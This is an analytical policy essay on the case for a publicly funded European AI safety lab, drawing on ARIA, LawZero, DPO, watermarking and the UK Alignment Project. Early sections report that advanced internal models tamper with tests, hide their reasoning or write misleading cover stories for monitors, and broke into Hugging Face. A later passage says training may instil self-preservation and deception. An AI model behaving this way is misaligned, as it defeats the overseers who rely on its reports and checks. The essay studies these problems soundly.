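In 2024, much of the evidence for the first premise came from embarrassing product failures. Juijn and colleagues recalled that an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine had produced messages urging users to divorce their partners, and that a Google model had generated advice to eat at least one rock a day. A sceptic could have called these ordinary faults in new products that the companies would correct in the next version.

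The evidence from late 2026 is harder to dismiss. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful models. According to the sources, these models have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

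Part of the trouble comes from reinforcement learning. A programming agent rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write good code, but it may also learn to tamper with the tests. More capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, including ways around safety measures. Developers have tried to catch this by having models write out their reasoning before they act, so that a monitor can read it. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitor. If so, the safeguard is failing in the models where it matters most, and waiting for the next version won't fix it.

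Most of these sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can examine the models they describe. People who speak to a reporter may also be more worried than their colleagues. But the companies' replies to Mills don't contradict the main point. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that it had delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve security. There has also been at least one public incident, in which unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

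A better objection is that research may not be able to solve an unsolved problem, at least not soon. The employees who want to stop training seem to hold something like this view. If they are right, governments should put their effort into a halt rather than a lab. But a halt would only delay training, and someone would still have to work out how to tell when it was safe to resume. The first premise therefore holds, although it covers only the technical requirements of trustworthiness, not others such as redress.

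The same evidence raises another difficulty for a public lab. If the worst problems appear only in the most powerful models, a lab that works with weaker ones may never see them.

### What competition does to safety research

Economists would expect companies to do too little safety research, because much of it is a public good. Any number of people can use a published finding without using it up, and the discoverer cannot easily charge them for it. Suppose a safety method costs 100 million euros to develop and is worth 40 million to each of five companies. It is worth 200 million to them together, but a company that paid for it alone and published it would lose 60 million, so each does better by waiting for another to pay. A company could keep the method secret and use it to win customers, but then its rivals' users would go without it.

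A race adds a second problem. Imagine two companies that each earn 5 billion euros a year if both take the time to make their models safe. A company that skips this work releases its models sooner and takes 3 billion in sales from a careful rival, but it also expects to lose 1 billion to accidents and lawsuits. These invented figures give the following annual earnings for the first company, in billions:

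| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| First company is careful | 5 | 2 |
| First company hurries | 7 | 4 |

Hurrying earns a company 2 billion more whatever its rival does, so both companies hurry and earn 4 billion each. They would earn 5 billion each if both were careful, but a company that was careful alone would earn only 2 billion. The accidents also hurt people whom the table leaves out, so the result is worse for society than for the companies.

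Research can change the payoffs in this game. If a public lab found a much quicker way to do the safety work, a careful company might lose only half a billion in sales to a rival that hurried. Being careful would then earn half a billion more than hurrying, whatever the rival did. Companies switch to being careful once the sales they lose through caution fall below the accident costs they pay themselves. Better methods reduce the lost sales, and liability law makes companies pay more of the accident costs, so a lab and a legal duty could each make the other more effective.

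Some evidence suggests that companies do behave this way. OpenAI publicly promised compute to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very capable AI. According to Juijn and colleagues, the company did not provide the promised compute because it considered work on capability more urgent. OpenAI later disbanded the team. Several employees of frontier labs also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

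But commercial pressure does not always work against safety. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides AI companies' business into four markets. Businesses and governments tend to avoid risk, so companies that sell to them have good reason to make their products safe. Consumers know less about what they are buying, and some of the harm may fall on other people. A company's internal use of AI is the hardest for outsiders to observe. According to Mills, the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would give customers the least influence over the most dangerous systems.

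### What companies study and what they leave out

Companies publish a lot of safety research, although the theory predicts that they will underinvest in it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

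In one study, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', after adjusting for papers with authors at several institutions. Google DeepMind published more papers on the subject than any of the six universities. Other researchers also cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more often than that of any of the universities. Citations measure attention rather than quality, but these figures make it hard to argue that companies ignore safety.

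The companies do neglect the period after a model's release. Their research increasingly focuses on alignment and on testing models in the laboratory. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of company papers matched. The companies produced 9 papers on medical uses and 8 on misinformation, while the universities produced 53 on each. Six company papers dealt with behavioural problems such as flattery and persuasion, and none of the behavioural papers from either group examined addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them. Only four papers in the whole collection concerned the moderation and filtering systems that companies place around their models.

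Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company that published a study of how its chatbot harms teenagers would provide evidence to the people suing it. They also blame a preoccupation with catastrophic future risks, which focuses attention on the model as the source of danger and away from the product around it.

These explanations are plausible but incomplete, because only 6 per cent of the universities' papers matched the same search. Universities neglected these subjects nearly as much, even though they do not sell chatbots. A likely reason is that the companies hold the records of how people use their products, and outside researchers lack access to them. A public lab without those records would face much the same problem. The search also misses relevant papers that use other words and research that companies never publish. Strauss and colleagues think companies are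 keeping more of their findings to themselves. If so, the companies do more of this research than the search found, but no one else can use the unpublished results.

CFG's idea of neglect instead concerns unusual technical approaches, but three of the four examples that Juijn and colleagues gave come from private companies. Their example of a system that joins neural networks to logical rules is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which solves geometry problems. Their example of mechanistic interpretability is Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude", a version of a commercial model whose internal patterns researchers had altered so that it kept turning conversations toward the Golden Gate Bridge. For "bounded" systems they link to Conjecture, a London start-up. The fourth example, mathematically guaranteed AI, comes from a public programme.

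Juijn and colleagues could fairly reply that a small project is not a serious attempt, and that companies spend far more on conventional models than on any of these ideas. Still, the second premise should be narrower. Companies do a lot of alignment research, especially where it improves their products. They have weaker reasons to study harm to outsiders, publish evidence against themselves, or spend heavily on designs that would make their existing models obsolete. The case for a public lab is strongest in these three areas.

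### The limits of regulation

Juijn and colleagues argued that law is too slow to correct these incentives, and gave the EU's AI Act as an example. Drafting began in 2020, and some of its requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect only in 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of them until August 2028, eight years after drafting began.

Their other objection was that harm could still reach Europe from places its law did not cover. If a developer ignored the European market, criminals could still use its model to attack European hospitals. Companies might also respond to European rules by withholding products, as Apple and Meta had recently done. This example now looks weaker than the first. Apple had blamed EU competition law, and Meta had blamed uncertainty about data protection, so neither case was really about the AI Act. After a delay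 of some months, both companies brought AI assistants to the EU, a market of 450 million people, in the spring of 2025.

The rules have since begun to affect what companies do. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that explains how to comply, but Meta refused. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. This state law can have national effects because most of the leading developers are based in California.

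So far, these rules have mainly changed what companies must write down and disclose. This is useful because a company can no longer quietly drop a safety framework. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced risk thresholds for their models by 2024, before either law required it. It is much harder to show that the rules have changed how companies train their models. In May 2026, CNAS still described the safeguards that developers build into models as discretionary.

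The third premise is therefore mostly right, but it supports a public lab less than it first appears to, because hardly anyone proposes regulation alone. CNAS also doubts that rigid rules can keep up with AI, and recommends using liability, insurance, transparency and government purchasing to make safety more profitable. These measures are much cheaper than a 30-billion-euro laboratory, and some of the pressure they would create already exists. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, which gives businesses a reason to ask for safer systems.

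A government that rejects regulation because it takes seven years may also find that a public lab is no faster. EFAI's work is due to start nearly three years after von der Leyen first proposed a research council, and programmes of the length CFG recommended would finish between 2032 and 2034, though individual results could come much sooner.

The better argument for the lab is that laws and incentives depend on methods that somebody has to invent. A legislature could require companies to prove that their models do not hide their reasoning, but the requirement would have little effect if nobody knew how to check. Insurers, likewise, cannot set a sensible premium for a risk they cannot measure. Research can also cross borders more easily than law. A developer outside the EU can use a European method as soon as it is published, although nothing obliges it to.

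### Why a public lab might choose differently

Juijn and colleagues expect a public lab to behave better than companies because it would involve people from more countries in its decisions, would not depend on profit, and would be more open. Involving more countries raises the question of whose values should count. As examples of companies being less open, they cite frontier labs that published safety reports well after releasing the models, and OpenAI, which had tied departing employees' shares to agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI has since promised to remove those conditions.

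CFG later added that a non-profit would escape the pressure to "release or perish". Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, likewise say that a lab working for society rather than shareholders would avoid much of the dangerous competition between companies. But they also suggest that this may be Europe's last chance to catch up, and raise the prospect of a multi-trillion-euro market share. A lab given that task would also be under pressure to release models, from ministers instead of investors.

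Existing publicly supported projects are a better guide than these expectations. Two of them, one British and one Canadian, have made the kind of bet CFG recommends.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the original aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. The programme's leaders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

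An electricity grid shows how the method works. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including uncertain things such as the wind and equipment failures. They then specify what the controller must not do, such as raise the daily chance of a blackout by more than one in a million compared with leaving the grid alone. An AI system designs a controller and produces a certificate, a mathematical object showing that the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Once the controller is running, a monitor compares the real grid with the model and can hand control to a simpler backup if they diverge.

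The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers forget that a flood can disable two substations at once, the certificate will hold for their model but may not hold for the real grid. The method also suits some tasks much better than others. Engineers can define a blackout precisely, but it is far from clear how anyone would specify mathematically that a chatbot must never manipulate a lonely user.

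The programme changed direction before it could test the full idea. It had planned to fund a team to train AI systems to use its mathematical tools, but ARIA cancelled that work and moved the 18 million pounds set aside for it, about 30 per cent of the budget, into building better tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. His forecast now looks sound, at least for mathematics in general. Mills reports that an unreleased Anthropic model has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

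ARIA dropped a second part of the plan because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved an assumption behind it. The programme had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would have been a valuable way to use it safely. It cancelled the next round of work on physical systems such as power grids and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely.

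Safeguarded AI is now building free tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a provably correct firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American defence programme, HACMS, set a good precedent by building software with such proofs. Parts of that software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. These proofs used to take too much human labour for large systems, but AI may remove that obstacle.

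This is a sensible use of public money, but it is a different project from the one ARIA announced, which aimed to steer how the most powerful AI operates. The new project is closer to defensive technology, since it mainly protects society from AI that others have built.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, launched the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He believes that the usual way of training AI is itself dangerous because it may give models goals that nobody intended. Pre-training on human writing may lead a model to copy human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding answers that people like may teach it to seek approval by deceiving them.

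Bengio's alternative, "Scientist AI", would make predictions without goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes how the system would learn to estimate how likely something is by looking for the hypotheses that best explain the evidence. It would also learn to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a thousand web pages praise a diet, an ordinary model trained on them may learn to produce the same praise. Scientist AI should learn that many people recommend the diet and then look for explanations, such as that the diet works or that someone is selling it.

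The safety argument depends on consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards the system for what its answers cause. Suppose a system were rewarded whenever its predictions of bank failures came true. It might learn that an alarming prediction can start a bank run and cause the failure it predicts. Training would not reward Scientist AI for such an effect, so it would have no incentive to cause one.

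Bengio and his colleagues have turned this into a mathematical argument. To do serious harm, the predictor would have to give many separate answers that were false in a coordinated way. Training does not favour such coordination, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that coordination would require. Under the conditions they state, training is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They acknowledge that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that others might build around the predictor. When LawZero published the argument in July 2026, it was still proposing experiments to test the assumptions.

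LawZero's first product would be a guardrail for other companies' agents. As SiliconANGLE (2025) describes it, the system would estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The guardrail would have to be extremely accurate to be practical. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A guardrail that catches nine of the ten but wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand would stop about a thousand harmless actions every day, and some customers would turn it off. LawZero sees no conflict between accuracy and safety in the predictor itself, but a guardrail still uses compute, delays the agent and sometimes blocks useful work. Even if the predictor has no hidden goals, it may not recognise rare dangers reliably enough for this use.

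Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero began with nearly 30 million dollars from private donors, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Bengio expected this to last about 18 months, until roughly the end of 2026. By July 2026, LawZero's staff had grown from 15 to about 40, and the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources.

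In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to it. The money will help pay for an office in Berlin and a partnership to provide compute in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The commitment made LawZero, a privately founded charity, one of the best-funded government-backed labs whose main purpose is safety. But philanthropists had already paid for the riskiest early stage, so LawZero is only partial evidence that states will be the first to back neglected ideas.

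### Neglected or just unpromising?

Companies may have good reasons for not investing heavily in mathematical guarantees or predictors without goals. They employ many of the world's best AI researchers and would profit enormously from a model that customers could trust completely, so perhaps their researchers have looked at these ideas and concluded that they won't work.

Safeguarded AI gives some support to both explanations. Companies sensibly avoided proving large programs correct because the work was slow and expensive. Then AI became good enough at mathematics to make it much cheaper, and the method began to look useful. ARIA saw this early and was right that the subject deserved attention. But it was wrong about which part needed public money, since its first plan included training work that it later concluded frontier labs would make unnecessary.

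It is too early to tell whether short-sightedness explains the frontier labs' lack of interest in Scientist AI. The explanation is plausible because companies are selling agents that act, and a system that only predicts is harder to turn into a popular product. But a guardrail that worked would be valuable to the same companies, and Patriquin cites a forecast that the wider market for AI trust, risk and security tools will reach 21 billion US dollars by 2035. So if Scientist AI performs well in large experiments, frontier labs will have an obvious reason to buy or copy it. If they still show no interest, that will be better evidence about their incentives than their lack of interest is today.

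A calculation with invented figures supports CFG's plan to fund several approaches at once. Suppose the companies' shared approach has a 30 per cent chance of producing trustworthy AI, and a public lab tries five others with a 10 per cent chance each. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is about 59 per cent. But real projects are rarely independent. ARIA's new tools, for example, rely on AI agents to write the proofs, and Ammann lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they do not, the companies' approach and ARIA's could fail together.

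ARIA's record on openness is encouraging. It said publicly which of its assumptions had failed and where it redirected the money, and a company with shareholders might have disclosed less. But this openness was partly its leaders' choice, since Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom-of-information law. LawZero also published the limits of its safety argument as a private non-profit, before the Canadian and German commitment. Public money doesn't guarantee openness, so a government that wants it should require it in the lab's statutes.

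The fourth premise credibly describes what a well-run public lab can do, but it is a weaker prediction of what such a lab will do, especially if its founders also expect it to win back market share.

### The premise that decides the rest

Even if the first four premises are true, frontier labs could ignore whatever a public lab published. Juijn and colleagues say little about how to prevent this, beyond hoping that a more transparent public lab would start a "race to the top" among its competitors.

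ARIA and LawZero have more specific plans. Dalrymple expects frontier labs to use ARIA's free tools for training, because a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests. That advantage would give companies a commercial reason to adopt the tools, though the tools would also help them build more capable models. LawZero wants to attach its guardrail to existing models. Its vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, told Patriquin she could imagine working with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer.

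The rest of the argument depends on whether companies will go along with such plans. Theory can show which methods they have reason to adopt, but the best evidence is what they have done with outside research in the past.

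## How commercial labs take up public research

Frontier labs do use outside research, but nothing obliges them to, and a method that works well in a university may still be a bad deal for a company. A company will generally adopt one when:

commercial value + avoided harm + kept commitments > safety cost

Commercial value is the extra revenue from customers who want a safer product. Avoided harm includes only harm that the company would have paid for through compensation, fines or lost business, so it leaves out most losses to third parties. Kept commitments are promises to regulators, employees or the public, and a company that breaks them loses credibility. The safety cost, often called the "alignment tax", is what a developer gives up by choosing the safer method, which can include compute, capability, engineers' time and an earlier release.

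Suppose a university group finds a way to make AI agents ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The prototype works, but it runs slowly and sometimes makes agents ignore harmless text. A public lab then spends 25 million euros on making it faster, testing it on several large models and writing reliable software. These invented figures show what the method is worth to one company before and after that work, in millions of euros over two years:

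| | Prototype | After public development |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | 15 | 15 |
| Avoided harm | 10 | 10 |
| Kept commitments | 5 | 5 |
| **Total benefit** | **30** | **30** |
| Compute | 12 | 7 |
| Lost capability | 8 | 4 |
| Engineering | 20 | 6 |
| Delay | 10 | 3 |
| **Total safety cost** | **50** | **20** |
| **Net gain to the company** | **−20** | **+10** |

The company refuses the prototype but adopts the finished version. If the attacks would also have cost outsiders 60 million euros that they could never recover from the company, even the prototype was worth adopting for society, since its total benefits of 90 million exceeded its cost of 50 million, but the company had no reason to count the outsiders' 60 million. Once the public lab has done its work, a single adoption produces a net benefit of 70 million, well above the 25 million of public money spent.

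Public development changes a company's decision only when the method's benefits to the company fall between the new cost and the old one, here between 20 and 50 million. If the benefits had been 55 million, the company would have adopted the prototype anyway, and the public lab would only have saved it money. If they had been 15 million, it would have rejected even the finished version. To find methods in this range, a lab needs a fair idea of companies' costs, which companies seldom publish.

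Engineering and delay account for 21 of the 30 million saved in this example. Reducing them mostly takes unglamorous work, such as fixing bugs, for which university researchers get little credit. A government-backed lab with permanent engineers could do this work much more easily, as long as its managers don't judge it mainly by its publications.

### From a paper to a product

Someone at a company has to notice a public result before the company can use it. The eleven institutions that Strauss and colleagues studied published nearly 1,200 papers on safety and reliability in about five years, and company researchers cannot try them all. Free code, tests on data that companies already know, and a reported number that a product manager cares about each improve a paper's chances.

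Next, the method has to work on a much larger model. Many methods don't, and universities can rarely find out in advance whether theirs will. *AI innovation*, an Atlantic Council brief by deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026), quotes a Stanford report that academics with access to AI chips typically have between one and eight, while industry researchers may have thousands. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a study of how to choose the settings for one training method, used 9,326 GPU-hours for one series of experiments on models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. A group with eight chips would have had to run all of them day and night for about seven weeks, and the models were still small by commercial standards.

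If a university stops before the large test, a company has to pay for it without knowing whether the method will work. Running that test is a good use of public compute. If the reported figure of 100 million GPU-hours a year for EFAI is right, one per cent of it would be enough to run that series of experiments more than a hundred times.

A method that passes the large test still has to fit a training system that its inventors have never seen, because companies keep their data, reward signals and much of their software secret. A safety method may rely on information that the company does not record, or a later stage of training may undo its effect. The company's engineers cannot fully describe these problems to the inventors without revealing secrets. Simple methods have an advantage because they need less adapting.

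Finally, the company has to keep using the method after release. A change to training costs money once per model, but a monitor that checks every answer might add 5 per cent to the cost of each one, so the company spends more on it as use grows. The company may also drop the method if customers complain about blocked requests, or if a new model needs a different version that nobody has time to build.

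The chances at each step multiply. If they were, for illustration, 60, 50, 40 and 80 per cent, fewer than one method in ten would get through all four steps. Raising the chance of a good fit from 40 to 80 per cent would double that number, which no amount of extra publicity could do.

### A method that spread

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) went through all four steps quickly. In 2023, most developers who wanted a model to give answers that people preferred used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has two stages. The developer first trains a "reward model" to predict which of two answers a person would choose. The main model then generates new answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, adjusts the main model so that its answers score well with the reward model, without letting it drift too far from where it started. The process is expensive and often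 unstable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers could skip the reward model. The Stanford team began with the aim of the older method, which is to get the highest reward while paying a penalty for drifting from the starting model. For a request x and an answer y, the best possible model under that aim is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

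π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to the answer, r is the reward, and β sets the size of the penalty. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 but is far too expensive to calculate. Solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

In the standard mathematical model of people's choices, the chance that someone prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels. What remains is how much more or less likely the model has become to give each answer, compared with the starting model. The developer can therefore train on the preferences directly, by minimising:

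loss = −log σ(β log(π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)))

Here y₁ is the answer that people preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, π is the model in training, and σ converts any number into a probability. If β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer a thousand times more likely and the rejected one a thousand times less likely, the formula implies an 80 per cent chance that a person would choose the preferred answer. Such a large increase is possible because any given long answer starts out extremely improbable. If people choose the preferred answer more than 80 per cent of the time, training further raises its probability relative to that of the rejected one.

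Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. In one test, models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58 per cent of the time. These improvements are modest, but DPO achieved them with almost no tuning and a much simpler training process.

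Fourteen months later, Meta used DPO to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion weights. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also tried methods such as PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Meta's engineers still had to adapt DPO, for example by excluding formatting markers from the calculation because including them made training less stable. Meta kept DPO for Llama 4 in 2025, though only as a light final step after reinforcement learning.

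Commercial value explains most of this uptake. DPO reduced Meta's costs and improved its product, so the company gave up nothing by adopting it. DPO's inventors had also used public data and fairly ordinary software, which made the method easy to try. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes the method's appeal to practical advantages, namely much simpler implementation and more stable training.

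Public money paid for part of the work on DPO. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge a grant from the US Office of Naval Research, seed money and some compute from Stanford, and fellowships for several team members. They don't say how much each source contributed, so DPO is evidence that companies adopt research funded partly with public money, but it doesn't show how much the public grant achieved.

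DPO mainly made preference training cheaper. Its dialogue experiment used Anthropic conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful answer. GPT-4 then judged the trained models on helpfulness, and the main experiments included no separate safety test. Whether DPO makes a model safer depends on which answers the developer marks as preferred. A company can use it to train a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon, or to flatter customers. The lower cost may have helped small developers who could not afford preference training before, but it also helped them release more capable products.

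It is also unclear how much earlier DPO arrived because of Stanford. Google researchers published SLiC-HF, another way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning, in the same month. Without DPO, companies would probably have had something similar within a year or so. DPO is therefore a clear example of companies adopting public research, but only weak evidence that such research steers AI development.

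It is also unusually easy to trace because Meta described Llama 3's training in detail. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, usually cover test results in more detail than training methods. A company could therefore use a publicly funded method to train a leading commercial model without the method's inventors or their government knowing.

### A method that companies held back

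The history of text watermarking is less encouraging. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise text from a particular AI model. It supports the transparency requirement in the European guidelines because a teacher or newspaper editor could use it to check whether a machine wrote a text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), from the University of Maryland, described one of the best-known methods. Its funders included the US Navy, the Air Force, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, as well as Amazon and Capital One.

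In a simple version, the software divides the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before the model chooses each word. The division looks random but depends on the previous word and a secret key. The software then makes green words slightly more likely. An ordinary 200-word passage will have about 100 green words, and the odds of it having 140 by chance are below one in ten million. The text reads normally, and only someone with the key can count the green words.

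OpenAI had its own watermarking prototype by the time this method appeared, so it didn't lack the technology. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But nearly 30 per cent of the ChatGPT users it surveyed that month said they would use the product less if it had a watermark and a rival's did not. The company held the prototype back.

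OpenAI also gave reasons other than losing customers. In the same survey, 69 per cent of users expected such a tool to lead to false accusations. OpenAI also argued that watermarking could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language, as TechSpot reported. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't seem to have deterred Google, which has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*.

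The main cost here was commercial, and more research would not have reduced it much. Engineers can make a watermark cheaper to run, harder to remove and less likely to affect the prose, but a student who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as her own will still prefer a chatbot without one. Public development reduces a safety method's technical drawbacks, but it can do little to stop customers who dislike what the method does from switching to a competitor.

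Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gave labs a new reason to watermark text by requiring developers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machines. In August 2026 Anthropic began marking the text of its new Claude models, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that it did so worldwide. According to the same report, Anthropic warned that heavy rewriting could defeat the mark and that text could carry it when Claude had only corrected a person's grammar. OpenAI followed in October with watermarks for text and code generated in the EU, according to Bonk's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) presents this as a response to the AI Act and calls the technology early and significantly limited.

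Even then, the Maryland group may not deserve much of the credit. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces Anthropic's version to Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and SynthID-Text to a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sketched at OpenAI in 2022. Publicly funded research still gave outsiders a method they could examine and attack, and it may have helped persuade lawmakers that watermarking was feasible.

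### The Alignment Project

Britain is trying to make companies more likely to use public research by involving them from the start. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on alignment, in July 2025 with a little over 15 million pounds. By February 2026 the total had passed 27 million, and the institute had announced the first 60 projects. Grants range from 50,000 to 1 million pounds, and some researchers also get compute and advice from the institute's staff.

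The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their budgets, their plans and their explanations of how the research would make a difference. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. The original criteria included "actionability", so the institute was considering practical use as well as scientific quality.

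LawZero's Scientist AI is among the winners. Another project, by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. It could influence how governments or companies set up AI agents, but it is unlikely to produce software that an engineer can simply install.

A Stanford project has a shorter route to a product. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. Today's optimisers can produce good models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The new optimiser's solutions should follow a known probability distribution, which might help developers steer training away from misaligned ones. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster. If it does, companies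 will have the same sort of reason to adopt it as they had for DPO. If it makes models easier to predict but slower to train, their decision will be a much better test of whether they will accept slower training for the sake of safety.

There is no public sign yet that a company has used a result from the Alignment Project in a commercial model, which is unsurprising less than a year after the first awards. The fund's future is a more immediate concern. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Turning a published method into a product can easily take longer than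 one grant lasts, and a team that has to seek new funding partway through may drop the engineering and write another paper instead.

Companies also pay for part of the project. OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only allows the fund to support more proposals that reviewers have already vetted. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI joined after the institute had built up its pool of proposals.

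Influence can also be less direct. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Zico Kolter, a member of the project's advisory board, also sits on OpenAI's board. Another of the seven advisers works for Google DeepMind. Neither fact suggests impropriety, and both people know the subject well. But a researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to propose a study of how a funder's chatbot harms teenagers. Nobody would have to reject a proposal that was never submitted, and outsiders could not detect this influence by checking how reviewers scored the applications.

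OpenAI thinks frontier labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams should test different assumptions and explore theory and "blue-sky ideas". This division of labour is sensible in some ways, and it fits CFG's argument for funding approaches that don't all depend on the same bet. But it gives outsiders the work furthest from a product and leaves the companies to decide what happens to it.

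A lab that helped pay for a project is more likely to read the results and may be willing to test them on a large model. The institute could keep this benefit and reduce the danger by using only public money for research on its funders' products. It could also require each contributing company to publish a yearly list of the funded methods it has tried and why it kept or dropped each one. The institute would then learn which drawbacks had stopped companies from using a method, without requiring them to reveal their training recipes.

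### What public research does for private innovation

Individual cases cannot show how much public research adds overall, but economists have made good estimates in other fields. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The effect of such grants is hard to isolate because governments give more money to promising subjects, where companies would have invented more anyway. The study therefore used quirks in the way NIH ranks and funds applications. Two projects of similar quality can get different funding decisions depending on which other applications were in the competition, so some research areas get more money than others largely by luck.

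When grants were linked to later patents through scientific papers, an extra 10 million dollars of NIH funding was found to lead to about 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, which suggests that counting only intended uses would miss much of the benefit. At the same rate, the Alignment Project's 27 million pounds would produce about ten patents, though there is no particular reason to expect the same rate in AI.

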